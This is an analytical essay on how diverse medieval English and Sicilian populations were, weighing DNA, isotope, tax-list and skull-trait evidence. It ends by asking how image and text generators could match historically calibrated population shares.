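Researchers have tested hundreds of English skeletons from the centuries between the end of Roman rule and the Norman Conquest, enough to describe groups of people rather than one individual like Beachy Head Woman. The DNA shows that much of the population in the east descended from people who had crossed the North Sea. Teeth show that many people died some distance from where they grew up. A few people also had recent ancestors from much farther away. An illustrator needs to keep these findings separate, because only some affect what a crowd would have looked like.

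### Ancestry from across the North Sea

Bede, a monk writing in the eighth century, described peoples from continental Europe settling in England. From the 1960s, many archaeologists doubted that large numbers had come. They thought small warbands had taken power and the local British population had adopted their language and customs. Until recently, geneticists had only eight English genomes from the period to test this idea.

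Gretzinger, Sayer and colleagues (2022), in *The Anglo-Saxon migration and the formation of the early English gene pool*, raised that number to 285. They analysed DNA from 460 medieval people from north-western Europe, including 278 from England. Most of those 278 came from cemeteries in the south and east used between about 450 and 850. Software divided each person's ancestry between two reference groups. Present-day northern Germans and Danes represented continental northern Europe, and present-day Irish, Scottish and Welsh people represented the population already living in Britain.

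The continental share of ancestry was about 1 per cent in English skeletons from the Bronze and Iron Ages, and averaged 76 per cent in the early medieval ones. Using ancient skeletons from England and Lower Saxony as the reference groups, instead of modern people, raised the average to 86 per cent. Men and women seem to have contributed about equally. A small male elite could not have had this effect, so the older theory of mass migration was at least partly right.

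The average applies to the people tested, not to England as a whole. The paper's abstract gives 76 per cent as an upper figure for eastern England. The continental share was much lower in the south and south-west, averaging less than 6 per cent at Worth Matravers on the Dorset coast.

People buried in the same cemetery could also have very different ancestry. At Hatherdene Close in Cambridgeshire, eight of the 17 people tested had only continental ancestry, while three had little or none. At Buckland, the cemetery near Dover, one family had only continental ancestry for at least three generations. Then a woman of entirely British ancestry joined the family, and her daughters and grandchildren had mixed ancestry.

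Two reference groups also could not explain several genomes from the south-east. The researchers had to add a third source, similar to Iron Age France, which accounted for up to 51 per cent of the ancestry they identified there. Genetic tests, like the skull comparisons, can assign people only to the groups they include.

Grave goods are a poor guide to ancestry. Women with mostly continental ancestry were more likely to be buried with them, especially brooches, but men were equally likely to be buried with weapons whichever ancestry they had. At Updown in Kent, a man of almost entirely British ancestry lay under a barrow with a seax, a large single-edged knife. At Oakington in Cambridgeshire, a woman with 60 per cent British ancestry was buried with silvered brooches and a whole cow. An illustration of armed, fair-haired Saxons ruling over shabby, dark-haired Britons would repeat an old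 story that is inconsistent with this evidence.

People of continental and British ancestry probably looked much alike, since their ancestors came from neighbouring parts of northern Europe. A generated crowd could therefore match the DNA evidence without showing any sign of the migration. Its variety would have to come from things like age, wealth and dress.

### Forty-two per cent grew up elsewhere

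DNA shows ancestry but not birthplace, so identifying the migrants themselves requires other evidence, such as the isotopes in their teeth. *Large-scale Isotopic Data Reveal Gendered Migration into early medieval England* (2025), by Leggett, Susanne Hakenbeck and Tamsin O'Connell, combines published and new isotope results. According to Current Archaeology's *Science Notes* (2026), the English part of the study covers 700 samples of tooth enamel, 296 of which (42.3 per cent) came from people who apparently grew up somewhere other than where they were buried.

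The researchers call this a minimum because people from the Low Countries, much of what is now France, and southern Scandinavia can look local in southern Britain. But the method can also mistake locals for migrants. Boiled and brewed drinks can cause this error, and so can a colder climate, which makes people seem to come from colder places. The University of Edinburgh's *Roots of medieval migration into England uncovered* reports evidence in the teeth of rapid cooling in the sixth and seventh centuries. The total depends heavily on oxygen results, which the climate affects, because 658 of the samples had them and only 295 had strontium results.

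The share of non-locals was fairly steady over time, apart from one rise from 38 to 47 per cent. Current Archaeology dates this rise to between the late sixth and late seventh centuries, while the University of Edinburgh describes a spike in the seventh and eighth. Either way, it came well after the traditional date of the Anglo-Saxon settlement, around 450 to 500, and mostly before the first recorded Viking raids. The colder climate may explain some of the rise, but not among people born after the cooling ended.

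Early in the period, men and women seem to have moved in similar numbers. From the Viking Age onwards, the samples include more migrant men, increasingly from Scandinavia, but earlier researchers had often chosen to test men buried with Scandinavian-style objects. Many people buried in Kent, Wessex and East Anglia had oxygen values like those of northern Germany and Jutland, while in the north-east more people seem to have come from farther south in Britain.

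People from Wales or Ireland can count as non-local, as can people who moved a short distance on to different rock, so the 42 per cent is not the share of people with distant ancestry. Hamerow, Leggett and colleagues (2024), in *Women of the Conversion Period*, warn that the places involved could be within a day's travel of each other. They tested seventh-century skeletons, over half of them from Kent, and judged the same people by three rules.

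| People tested | Oxygen outside the local range | Probably grew up over 10 km away | Probably grew up over 100 km away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with rich graves | 15% (4 of 26) | 35% (9 of 26) | 19% (5 of 26) |
| Women with poor graves | 17% (3 of 18) | 67% (12 of 18) | 39% (7 of 18) |
| Men | 36% (13 of 36) | 53% (19 of 36) | 44% (16 of 36) |

The second and third columns combine oxygen and strontium to estimate where each person probably grew up. Two-thirds of the women with poor graves were non-local by one rule, but one-sixth were by another. A figure such as 42 per cent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

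Hamerow and colleagues investigated whether women buried with gold, amulets or other rich objects had come from far away to marry. Written sources describe royal brides who married outside their own people, sometimes as a pledge of peace. Three young women or girls buried on beds in Cambridgeshire, one with a gold and garnet cross, seemed to fit this pattern, because their teeth suggested they had not grown up in England. In the larger sample, however, women with rich graves were more likely than those with poor graves to have grown up nearby. The groups are small, and a gap as wide as the one in the 10 km column would appear by chance about one time in fifteen. Still, the result doesn't support always depicting the woman with the most gold as a foreign bride.

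More people of both sexes moved over 10 km in the Conversion Period than in the fifth and sixth centuries. The Past's *New evidence of women's mobility during the Conversion Period* suggests this could reflect more marriages between communities.

Comparing teeth with DNA also indicates that many people with continental ancestry were probably born in England and inherited that ancestry from earlier arrivals. Leggett found fewer first-generation migrants between the fifth and eighth centuries than the DNA alone might suggest. One of the mixed-ancestry daughters at Buckland was probably born in England too. Many of the migrants probably came from other parts of Britain or from just across the North Sea, so they might not have stood out.

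### Two people with a West African grandparent

Some people did have ancestry from much farther away, including the two seventh-century people mentioned earlier, who had recent West African ancestors. One was a girl aged 11 to 13 buried at Updown in Kent, and the other was a man aged 17 to 25 buried at Worth Matravers.

Sayer, Gretzinger and colleagues (2025) estimate in *West African ancestry in seventh-century England* that each had 20 to 40 per cent sub-Saharan African ancestry, closest to that of present-day West African groups such as the Yoruba and Mende. The researchers also used DNA to identify the girl's maternal grandmother, aunt and great-grandfather in the same cemetery. None of these relatives had measurable African ancestry, so hers must have come from her father's side, and the researchers conclude that one of her father's parents was entirely of African descent.

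A news item, *Two 7th-century people found with West African ancestry* (2025), gives the girl's West African share as 33 per cent but traces it to a great-grandparent. That share is too high for a single great-grandparent, who contributes about an eighth of a person's ancestry, as Alice's great-grandfather from Tunis did. A grandparent contributes about a quarter. One program dated the mixing to 3.47 generations before the girl, which might favour the great-grandparent, but its margin of error ran from zero to ten generations, so the ancestry share is the better evidence.

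Researchers know less about the man because his DNA was poorly preserved, and they could read only about 36,000 of the 1.24 million positions they looked for. His Y chromosome and the rest of his DNA both pointed to West African ancestry, and *Ancient genomes reveal cosmopolitan ancestry and maternal kinship patterns* (Foody, Dulias and colleagues, 2025) places the African ancestor at about the grandparent level. Sayer and colleagues report that the man had 77.4 per cent western British and Irish ancestry, while Foody and colleagues give that figure for the whole cemetery. It fits the man better, because it leaves room for one African grandparent, and the cemetery had very little continental ancestry to make up the rest.

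Both were buried much like their neighbours. The girl had a knife, a comb, a spoon and a decorated pot. Sayer and colleagues suggest the comb might relate to African traditions of grooming, or to pressure on the girl to look like those around her. The suggestion seems weak, because her aunt, who had no measurable African ancestry, also had a comb and a spoon at her left hip. The man had eaten the same sort of food as others at Worth Matravers. He shared a grave with an older, unrelated man whose head rested on a limestone anchor, and Foody and colleagues suggest the two may have been master and apprentice.

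Nobody knows how the African grandparents or their children reached England. Sayer and colleagues think that the ancestors left the southern edge of the Sahara between the mid-sixth and early seventh centuries, when the Byzantine Empire ruled much of the North African coast. They consider movement along trade routes more plausible than slavery. But firm archaeological evidence of large-scale trade across the Sahara dates only from around 700, so the route remains a guess.

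Their appearance is uncertain too. Sayer and colleagues write that the girl's African ancestry "may or may not have been visible" in her hair, face and skin. A portrait could reasonably show her with brown skin and tightly curled hair, or looking like her cousins.

### Two in 24, or two in 287?

Researchers have analysed DNA from six people at Updown and 18 at Worth Matravers, and two of the 24, or 8 per cent, had a West African grandparent. A developer might use that proportion to generate seventh-century English crowds in which one person in twelve has recent African ancestry.

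That would be a serious mistake, because these two cemeteries are in the calculation only because the two people were found there. It is like estimating how common lottery winners are by visiting two streets where winners live. The proper comparison is with everyone researchers tested who could have produced the same finding.

When Foody and colleagues compared a man from Worth Matravers in Dorset with other people of the period, only he and the Updown girl had a substantial West African component. Gretzinger and colleagues had 285 early medieval genomes from England, excluding the Updown girl, whose ancestry seemed to deserve separate discussion. Adding her and the Dorset man makes 287 people, so the two make up 0.7 per cent. The isotope study used DNA from 316 people for comparison, and with that total the share would be 0.6 per cent.

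| What the figure measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People with a West African grandparent at the two cemeteries | 2 of 24 | 8% |
| People with a West African grandparent among all the genomes | 2 of 287 | 0.7% |
| West African share of all the ancestry in the genomes | 2 × 30% of 287 | 0.2% |

The figure in the last row is calculated by assuming that each person had 30 per cent African ancestry, the middle of the estimated range. It is much smaller than the figure in the second row because most of these two people's ancestors were European.

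The choice of denominator would visibly change generated pictures. If each picture showed twenty villagers, a rate of 8 per cent would put someone with a West African grandparent in about 82 pictures out of every hundred, compared with about 13 at 0.7 per cent. In some of those 13 pictures, that person would look no different from the neighbours.

Even 0.7 per cent is a rough estimate. If the 287 people were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.5 per cent. But the sample isn't random. It comes mostly from the south and east, includes many relatives and leaves out nearly everyone who was cremated. A port could have had a higher share than an inland village. The sample is still much better evidence about England than two cemeteries chosen for their results.

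Ceiridwen Edwards, one of the researchers, told Antiquity that the findings showed "the cosmopolitan nature of England" in the period. That description is fair if it means that English villages had family ties reaching as far as West Africa, but it would be misleading if readers imagined a population as mixed as a modern city's.

### Sicily

Muslim armies invaded Byzantine Sicily in 827, and Christian Normans conquered the island in the eleventh century. In *Genetic histories of individuals from multi-faith medieval Sicily*, Monnereau, Orecchioni and colleagues (2026) tested 111 people from 18 sites. They recovered enough DNA for genome-wide analysis from 32, who lived between the fifth and fifteenth centuries.

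Two men from Castello San Pietro in Palermo, one of the earliest Islamic cemeteries in the study, show how varied the city's people could be. One had almost entirely sub-Saharan African ancestry, closest to that of modern West Africans. The other had no detectable African ancestry, and his DNA resembled that of northern and eastern Europeans. Both had Islamic burials. Neither showed signs of recently mixed ancestry, so each had either travelled a very long way or descended from people who had. At La Gancia, another cemetery in Palermo, two men had DNA like that of modern North Africans.

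Three of the 32 people, or 9 per cent, had substantial sub-Saharan African ancestry. That is more than ten times the English figure, and it is based on the whole group, with no cemeteries selected after the results were known. The sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 25 per cent, even if archaeologists had picked the skeletons at random from across the island.

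The two samples also overlap only partly in date, because most of the English genomes are from before 850 and many of the Sicilian ones are from after it. The earliest medieval Sicilians, from about 500 to 800, are a closer match. They lived in roughly the same centuries as the Updown girl, and before the Muslim conquest. Most of them had some North African ancestry, and four also seemed to have a little from West Africa. North African ancestry was therefore common in the Sicilian sample when hardly anyone in the English sample had recent African ancestors.

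This also means the conquest did not replace Sicily's population, although it may have brought more people from distant places. However, the radiocarbon date ranges for 77 people overlap at least two of the five periods into which Monnereau and colleagues divided the Middle Ages, so some of them may have lived under a different regime from the one assigned to them.

A generator that gave Sicilian Muslims one look and Christians another would usually be wrong, because burial rites rarely matched ancestry. Genetically, some people buried as Muslims were close to modern Europeans, and at least one Christian resembled the people in Islamic graves. The exception was Segesta, a rural site with adjacent Muslim and Christian cemeteries, where the two groups differed genetically. Muslims and Christians may also have dressed alike in Palermo, where the Muslim traveller Ibn Jubayr reported in 1184 that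 they shared fashions, although they lived in different quarters.

Monnereau and colleagues could not tell from the graves whether the people with unusual ancestry were free, because they were buried like those around them. Both Africans and Europeans were enslaved in Sicily under Islamic rule, but others came as soldiers or merchants, or fled famine and war. An illustrator who depicted the West African man in Palermo as a slave or a merchant would be guessing.

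By the late Middle Ages, the Sicilians tested had less African ancestry and were genetically closer to modern Sicilians and other Europeans. This change is uncertain because most of the later genomes come from the Christian cemetery at Segesta, but a picture of Palermo in 1000 could still be a poor guide to the island in 1300.

A generator therefore needs a place and a century to show the right people, because "a medieval street" doesn't identify any single population. In a Cambridgeshire village in 600, most people might have had ancestors from across the North Sea, while on the Dorset coast fifty years later most had British ancestors. In Palermo around 1000, a West African and a northern or eastern European could be buried in the same Muslim cemetery.

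## How diverse was late medieval London, and why is that disputed?

Historians broadly agree that around 6 per cent of Londoners in the fifteenth century had come from abroad, mostly from nearby parts of Europe. There is much less agreement about how many Londoners had ancestors from farther away. Tax lists don't show ancestry, so the main evidence is a set of skulls, some from a Black Death cemetery. The researchers who classified the skulls think London had a substantial Black community. The best-known objection is that skulls are too weak a basis for that conclusion.

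### The tax on foreigners

In 1440 Parliament began taxing "aliens", people born outside the realm, partly because of popular unrest against them. According to Lutkin (2016), in *Medieval merchants and money*, householders paid 16d and other adults 6d, while children under twelve and foreign women with English husbands paid nothing. Parliament renewed the tax several times up to 1487 but kept exempting more nationalities, and only the assessments of 1440 and 1483 covered England's foreigners thoroughly.

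The tax lists supply much of the database *England's Immigrants*, which names 65,000 foreigners who lived in England between 1330 and 1550. According to the University of York's *Living and working together* (2015), it has 14,500 names for 1440, when England had about two million people. That is 0.7 per cent of the population, which the researchers raised to 1 per cent to allow for gaps in the records. A University of York announcement from 2011 gave at least 20,000 foreigners in a population of 2.5 million, or 0.8 per cent.

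Other estimates make larger allowances for people the collectors missed. Ormrod, Lambert and Mackman (2018), in *Immigrant England, 1300-1550*, put the immigrant share at more than 2 per cent, and Our Migration Story's *Becoming English* gives a possible range of 2 to 4 per cent. All of these figures leave out immigrants' English-born children.

Foreigners made up a much larger share of the population in London. The historian J. L. Bolton calculated that about 3,400 foreign men, women and children lived in the city and its suburbs in 1483–84, at least 6 per cent of the population. Sylvia Thrupp, who studied the same tax in the 1950s, had suggested 2 to 4 per cent. Using Bolton's assumptions, Lutkin estimates that about 3,540 foreigners lived there in 1441.

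More than half of Bolton's total is an allowance for people not on the 1483 list. According to The National Archives, the list names 1,595 taxpayers and leaves out Italian, Hanseatic and Castilian merchants, who were exempt. Bolton also added 720 children, assuming two per household. Six per cent is therefore a careful estimate of London's foreign-born population more than a century after the Black Death. No similar list exists for 1350 because, as Our Migration Story's *Alien subsidies in Medieval England* explains, the alien subsidies were the first tax of their kind in England.

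### Where London's foreigners came from

London's assessors did not record nationality until 1483, so the origins of most taxpayers are unknown. Lutkin could suggest an origin for only about 3,500 of nearly 17,000 entries, sometimes just from a surname such as "Frenchman". Half of these were "Teutonic", "Doche" or Flemish, overlapping labels for people from Germany and the Low Countries. A third were Italian, and Scots and French people made up about 6 per cent each. The true French share was probably higher, because French names are hard to spot. The smaller groups included 27 Greeks, 16 Icelanders and two "Indians", but Lutkin's table has no African category.

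The mix of foreigners was different outside London. *England's Immigrants, 1330–1550* (2020) counts about 4,500 entries in the whole database for people from France (including Normans and Bretons), 4,000 for Germans and people from the Low Countries, and 3,000 for Scots. In much of England, a Scottish servant would therefore have been a more typical foreigner than a Genoese merchant, who would have been found mainly in London or a port such as Southampton.

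Foreigners clustered in certain parts of London. One of the earliest assessments listed 170 in Langbourn ward and 136 in Tower ward, but only 24 in Cheap ward. Five in six of the people the collectors listed between 1441 and 1488 were male, but this exaggerates the imbalance because foreign wives of Englishmen were exempt.

Some people also have more than one entry. Florence Hynk, a male embroiderer from Germany or the Low Countries, appears at least eight times over 42 years. The total number of entries for the whole period therefore can't be used as a head count.

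These lists could have included people of African descent whom historians cannot identify. Collectors left some servants unnamed, such as the two foreign servants of the Italian merchant Benedetto Borromei in 1449. Traders in Italian and Spanish markets sold enslaved people from Africa and eastern Europe, and some merchants brought their households to London. People of African descent born in London would not have owed the tax.

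### Seventeen skulls

Rebecca Redfern, a curator at London Museum, and the anthropologist Joseph Hefner tried to find such people with the skull-trait method. *Bioarchaeological evidence for Black women in 14th-century London* (Redfern and Hefner, 2021) describes their first study, published in 2019. That study covered 41 adults from East Smithfield, a cemetery the city set up for plague victims and used from 1348 to 1350.

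The researchers concluded that about 30 per cent of the 41 people were not of white descent. Seven had skulls that resembled African reference samples or gave mixed results that included African ones. Another five had Asian or partly Asian results, which the researchers thought were probably false positives caused by a lack of data.

In the second, larger study, *Race, Population Affinity, and Mortality Risk during the Second Plague Pandemic*, Redfern, DeWitte and colleagues (2023) classified 145 adults from three London burial grounds. They scored five features around the nose and eyes and used a statistical model to compare each skull with reference samples from around the world.

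| Burials | Skulls | European | African | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Smithfield, 1348–50 | 40 | 32 | 5 | 3 |
| St Mary Graces, 1350–1400 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Non-plague burials, 1100–1250 and 1400–1540 | 96 | 87 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 145 | 121 | 17 | 7 |

The model put 17 of the 145 people, or 11.7 per cent, in the African group. The share was 18 per cent among the plague burials and 8 per cent among the others. The researchers calculated that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in thirteen.

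Much of the gap comes from St Mary Graces, an abbey next to the East Smithfield plague cemetery. The researchers' list describes the nine burials at the abbey as "potential plague". The researchers classed seven of the nine skulls as African or Asian, so either the abbey buried a very unusual group or the method does not work well on these skulls. At East Smithfield alone, the African share was 12.5 per cent.

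The total of 11.7 per cent does not describe London in any particular year. Most of the non-plague skeletons came from St Mary Spital, a hospital, and the researchers left out its burials from 1250 to 1400 to avoid including plague victims. The skeletons were also not a random sample of the dead. The researchers included only 49 of the 835 skeletons recorded from East Smithfield and the first phase of St Mary Graces, because the method needs a well-preserved face and skull.

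Some classifications changed between the two studies. In 2019, four of the seven people with possible African ancestry had conflicting results that also pointed to Europe or Asia. In 2023, three of the four were listed as African and the fourth, a woman, as white European. There may be good reasons for each change, but simple counts don't show how uncertain these cases were.

Redfern and colleagues also found that women in the African group had about three times European women's risk of dying of plague, which they attribute to the effects of racism and hard domestic labour. The estimate is based on seven women, and its margin of error runs from 1.4 to 7.5 times. They found no such difference among men.

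If plague did kill people of African descent at a higher rate, the plague cemeteries would overstate their share of London's population, but only by a limited amount. The researchers put the city's overall death toll at 60 per cent, so even if everyone in a minority had died, its share of the dead would have been about 1.7 times its share of the population before the plague.

### The case that nobody had looked

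Redfern and colleagues argue that scholars assumed medieval England was entirely white without testing this. Most archaeologists in Britain and the rest of Europe do not record ancestry when they examine skeletons, and British standards did not include it until 2017. Written records mostly describe wealthy men, and many of these records were lost when Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries. Redfern and Hefner add that a lack of evidence for African Londoners does not show that there were none.

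Redfern and colleagues also think that scholars have overlooked evidence in well-known texts. In Chaucer's *Cook's Tale*, the London apprentice Perkyn Revelour is "brown as a berry" and has black hair. The researchers follow a recent reading of him as a Black Londoner. This is possible, but Chaucer also uses the phrase for the Monk's horse, and he describes a sailor turned brown by the summer sun. The phrase shows that Perkyn was dark, but not where his family came from.

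Even so, we can't use the general argument to estimate how many Black Londoners there were, because a lack of records is equally compatible with a share of 0.1 per cent and a share of 10 per cent.

Some of the study's claims go further than its evidence. It mentions earlier preliminary data in which Black people appeared to make up 20 to 30 per cent of the population, but its own 145 skulls would give 11.7 per cent even if every classification were right. It also says that nearly 18,000 foreigners came to London between 1336 and 1584. That number appears to come from Lutkin's figure of 17,376, which counts entries rather than individuals and includes people like Hynk many times.

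The tax records don't rule out a share of 11.7 per cent, but they make it somewhat surprising. If 3,400 foreigners were 6 per cent of London and its suburbs, the total population was about 57,000, and 11.7 per cent of it would be 6,600 people. That is nearly twice the number of foreigners of every nationality, so most of the 6,600 would have to have been born in England. Redfern and Hefner think many people of African descent belonged to families that had lived in England since the eleventh century. But such families would probably have married into the rest of the population over three centuries, which would make their ancestry harder to see in a skull.

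### Abulafia's objection

In *Was the Black Death racist?*, the historian David Abulafia rejects the 2023 study. He points out that its evidence comes from skulls, not DNA, which would be much more comprehensive, and that only nine plague victims were classed as African. He adds that childhood diet and the age of puberty affect skull shape, and that famine was common in the fourteenth century. He accepts that an occasional formerly enslaved African sailor could have reached London on a Genoese or Catalan ship.

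Abulafia gets some details wrong. He describes the evidence as skull measurements, although the researchers scored features by eye. He associates the plague victims with London's Crossrail tunnels, but those in this study came from a site excavated in the 1980s. He also leaves out the eight people from other burials whom the model classed as African. Much of his article is about the researchers' politics, which has no bearing on whether they classified the skulls correctly.

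His point about DNA is much stronger, especially since DNA overturned the skull-based identification of Beachy Head Woman. His point about diet is weaker, because Redfern and colleagues chose five features known to be at least partly inherited. But even inherited features overlap between populations, so we can't judge the London result without knowing how often the method classes a European skull as African, and neither side gives that figure.

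### Correcting for mistakes

When a test sorts people into a group, its **sensitivity** is the share of people in the group whom it correctly identifies. Its **specificity** is the share of people outside the group whom it correctly rules out, as in the colour predictions from DNA. Specificity matters more when the group is small, as with the face classifiers.

If 25 of 1,000 Londoners had African ancestry, a test with 80 per cent sensitivity would identify 20 of them. If its specificity were 90 per cent, it would also wrongly identify about 98 of the other 975. The total would be 118 people, or 11.8 per cent, almost exactly the figure from the skulls, although the true share would be 2.5 per cent.

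The same reasoning can be run backwards to estimate the true share from the observed one:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The first three rows of the table apply this to the 11.7 per cent from London, using illustrative error rates. The last two use results from a real test of the method, explained below. The final column shows how many of the 17 people we would expect to have African ancestry.

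| Error rates | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share | Correct among the 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 80% | 88% | 0% | 0 |
| Illustrative | 80% | 90% | 2.5% | 3 |
| Illustrative | 80% | 95% | 9% | 10 |
| South African test, strict | 77% | 98% | 13% | 15 |
| South African test, broad | 97% | 90% | 2% | 2 |

A difference of seven percentage points in specificity changes the estimate from nobody to one Londoner in eleven. The formula gives a number slightly below zero in the first row because errors alone would produce more African classifications than the researchers found.

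The study's models had a reported accuracy of about 75 to 80 per cent with up to seven reference groups, so they put one reference skull in four or five into the wrong group. This is neither sensitivity nor specificity, because the wrong group need not be the African one. If a model misplaced a fifth of European skulls and spread them evenly over six other groups, about 3 per cent of Europeans would be classed as African, and the specificity would be about 97 per cent. If half of the misplaced skulls went into the African group, the specificity would be 90 per cent.

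The Asian results are a reason for caution about the model. Redfern and colleagues say that the probabilities behind them were weak. If all seven people were really European, the model misclassified at least 7 of 128 European skulls, or about 5 per cent, before counting any wrongly classed as African.

### How often the method fails

The best available error rates come from modern South Africa. Liebenberg, L'Abbé and Stull (2024) tested the skull-trait method on 660 black, white and "coloured" South Africans whose group was documented, in *Exploring cranial macromorphoscopic variation and classification accuracy in a South African sample*. "Coloured" is the South African term for a group with mixed African, European and Asian ancestry. White South Africans mostly descend from Dutch, French, German and English settlers, so their ancestry makes them a reasonable stand-in for medieval Londoners.

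Among the skulls used to build it, the model correctly classified 127 of 165 black South Africans, a sensitivity of 77 per cent. It classed only three of 165 white South Africans as black, a specificity of 98 per cent. Adjusting for these rates gives a corrected share for London of 13 per cent, slightly higher than the observed share.

However, the model classed another 14 white South Africans as coloured. If those count as mistakes too, the specificity falls to 90 per cent and the corrected share for London to about 2 per cent. The broader count may be a better guide to the London results, because three of the people listed as African in 2023 had mixed results in 2019.

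Even the broad count could be too favourable to the London study, which used five features. Liebenberg and colleagues used 16, and their model became less accurate whenever they removed some. Their South African model also chose among only three local groups, all of which it had been trained on.

The features overlap a great deal between populations. Two-thirds of black South Africans had the widest category of nasal opening, but so did 12 per cent of white South Africans. If those rates held in a city where 95 per cent of people were of European descent, most people with the widest nasal openings would be European.

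Scoring by eye adds further uncertainty. When two observers scored the same ten skulls, they agreed well on four of the five features used in London, but they agreed on the shape of the nasal bones only slightly more often than chance would predict. Results can also depend on which version of the method is used. *How Physical and Molecular Anthropology Interplay in the Creation of Biological Profiles* applied two versions to the skulls of 21 unidentified migrants and got inconsistent results for five.

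Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. With 17 cases in 145, the underlying share before correcting for misclassification could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 18 per cent. Even if the method's specificity were known to be exactly 90 per cent, the corrected share could be anywhere from zero to 11 per cent.

These corrections mainly concern people whose ancestry was entirely or mostly African. The method would probably miss many people with one African grandparent, like the two seventh-century people buried on the south coast. London could therefore have had fewer people with mostly African ancestry than estimated from the skulls, but more with a little African ancestry.

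### Genomes from Cambridgeshire

Genome-wide DNA avoids most of these problems, and the largest set from late medieval England comes from Cambridge and its surroundings. Hui, Scheib and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic history of Cambridgeshire before and after the Black Death*, sequenced 275 people from parish churchyards, a friary, a hospital, a plague pit and several later cemeteries. The 109 people with enough DNA to study ancestry in detail all had northern and western European ancestry, with no sign of anyone from farther away.

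None of the 109 people had such ancestry, but others in the county may have. If 2.7 per cent of local people had it, a random group of 109 would still include none of them about one time in twenty, so 2.7 per cent is a reasonable upper limit. However, thirteen of the 109 lived after the Middle Ages, and using only the 96 medieval people raises the limit to 3.1 per cent.

The sample was fairly well suited to finding outsiders. Nearly half of the 96 people were inmates of the Hospital of St John, which cared for the poor and sick. None of the hospital's dead were related to each other, and they were genetically more varied than people buried elsewhere in the area. One person from the hospital and one villager from Cherry Hinton had DNA like that of modern Dutch and Danish people, and their tooth enamel suggests they grew up outside the area. The study's methods could not distinguish people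 from Kent or Lincolnshire from locals.

Hui and colleagues also looked at 39 genetic variants that affect eye, hair and skin colour, and found no significant change in how common they were during or after the late Middle Ages. A crowd in medieval Cambridge would therefore probably have had much the same range of colouring as people whose families have long lived in eastern England.

London was the country's largest port, with perhaps 80,000 people before the plague, while Cambridge was a middle-sized market town. London's share of foreigners was several times the national average, and its Italian merchants had links to the Mediterranean slave trade. Africans who came to England would have been much more likely to live in London than in Cambridge, so little can be inferred about London from a limit of 3 per cent in Cambridge.

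The Cambridgeshire result is some evidence against the idea that many families of African descent had lived in England since the eleventh century. If they made up a tenth of London, some of their descendants would probably have moved to towns within a few days' travel. The genomes don't show any, although the study could easily have missed a few.

### DNA from London's plague cemeteries

No genome-wide ancestry results seem to have been published for London's plague burials, although geneticists have extracted DNA from them. *Genetic resiliency and the Black Death* analysed complete mitochondrial genomes from 264 medieval people in London and Denmark. Mitochondrial DNA passes from mother to child, so it would miss an African father or paternal grandfather. Live Science's *'Black death' survivors had plague-resistant genes* describes another project, which collected 318 samples from East Smithfield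 and other London burials to find genes that helped people survive the plague, not to estimate where their ancestors came from.

Genome-wide tests of even a few of the 17 people would be very informative. If the specificity is about 90 per cent, only two or three of the 17 should have substantial African ancestry, but if it is 98 per cent, most should. Some of the skeletons may not contain enough DNA to test.

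The Cambridgeshire skeletons could provide a second test. Their genomes show European ancestry, so specialists could score the best-preserved skulls without knowing the DNA results and run the scores through the same model. The share wrongly classified as African would be the false-positive rate for medieval English skulls, which is needed to assess the London estimate.

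## What would it mean for a generated population to be calibrated?

Every generated picture of a London street shows some mixture of people, so a developer can't wait for geneticists to test the disputed skulls before choosing a mixture. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, recommend comparing the distribution a model produces with the one it should produce. A developer can estimate the first by counting the model's outputs, but the second is much harder to determine when nobody counted the population at the time.

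Calibration is also harder to check here than in weather forecasting. A forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts can see whether the percentages were right. Nobody will get such feedback about London in 1350. A generated crowd can match the evidence and still be misleading if the evidence is.

### Fixing the scene and stating a range

A group's share has a clear meaning only for a particular place, date and social role. About 6 per cent of the people in London and its suburbs in the 1480s were foreign-born, but an early tax assessment listed seven times as many foreigners in Langbourn ward as in Cheap ward. A picture of aldermen at dinner should probably include fewer foreigners than a picture of a quayside.

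*Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* lets the reference distribution depend on the prompt. If someone asks for an athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup, for example, a set of pictures showing only men is correct. The paper calls choosing the reference a main challenge and suggests using censuses, or collections of face photographs balanced by race, gender and age, but neither would help with images of a fourteenth-century street.

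For such a street, someone has to write down the lowest and highest share the evidence supports for each group, and say whether the share refers to birthplace, ancestry or appearance. For foreign-born Londoners in the 1480s, a range of 2 to 7 per cent would cover the main estimates. For Londoners of African ancestry around 1350, the range would have to run from almost nothing to about 13 per cent. Even that range rules out, for example, a street where half the people are of African descent.

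In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) built a system that makes the choice of target visible. For each request, a language model looks up each group's share, cites its sources and gives a confidence score. The system records all of this, so anyone who disagrees with the target can see what it was. It then divides the pictures among the groups according to those shares.

Their default for weak evidence would be a mistake for historical scenes, however. When the language model finds no reliable figures, the system gives equal shares to six skin types, from palest to darkest, unless the user chooses otherwise. That is defensible for "a smiling person", who could be anyone. Applied to London in 1350, it would give half the people one of the three darker skin types, but a lack of exact figures is no reason to think that all six types were equally common.

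### Measuring the gap

Suppose two text generators each write one-line biographies of 1,000 Londoners in 1483, each with a birthplace. Generator A has a strong diversity instruction, while Generator B always picks the most likely birthplace. For the reference shares, we assume that 6 per cent of Londoners were foreign-born and that a third of those came from southern Europe or beyond, roughly as the tax lists suggest.

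| Birthplace | Reference | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 94% | 80% | 100% |
| Elsewhere in northern Europe | 4% | 12% | 0% |
| Southern Europe or beyond | 2% | 8% | 0% |

A simple way to compare them is the total variation distance, one of the measures that Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, use for this purpose:

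distance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |shown share − reference share|

For Generator A, the differences are 14, 8 and 6 percentage points, so the distance is 14 points, meaning that 14 of every 100 biographies would need a different birthplace for the set to match the reference. For Generator B, the differences are 6, 4 and 2 points, so the distance is 6 points.

By this measure, the generator that left out every foreigner did better. Nizam and Davis sum the squared differences instead, which gives 0.030 for A and 0.006 for B, the same ranking. Leaving out a small group produces only small differences, so it hardly affects any measure based on their size.

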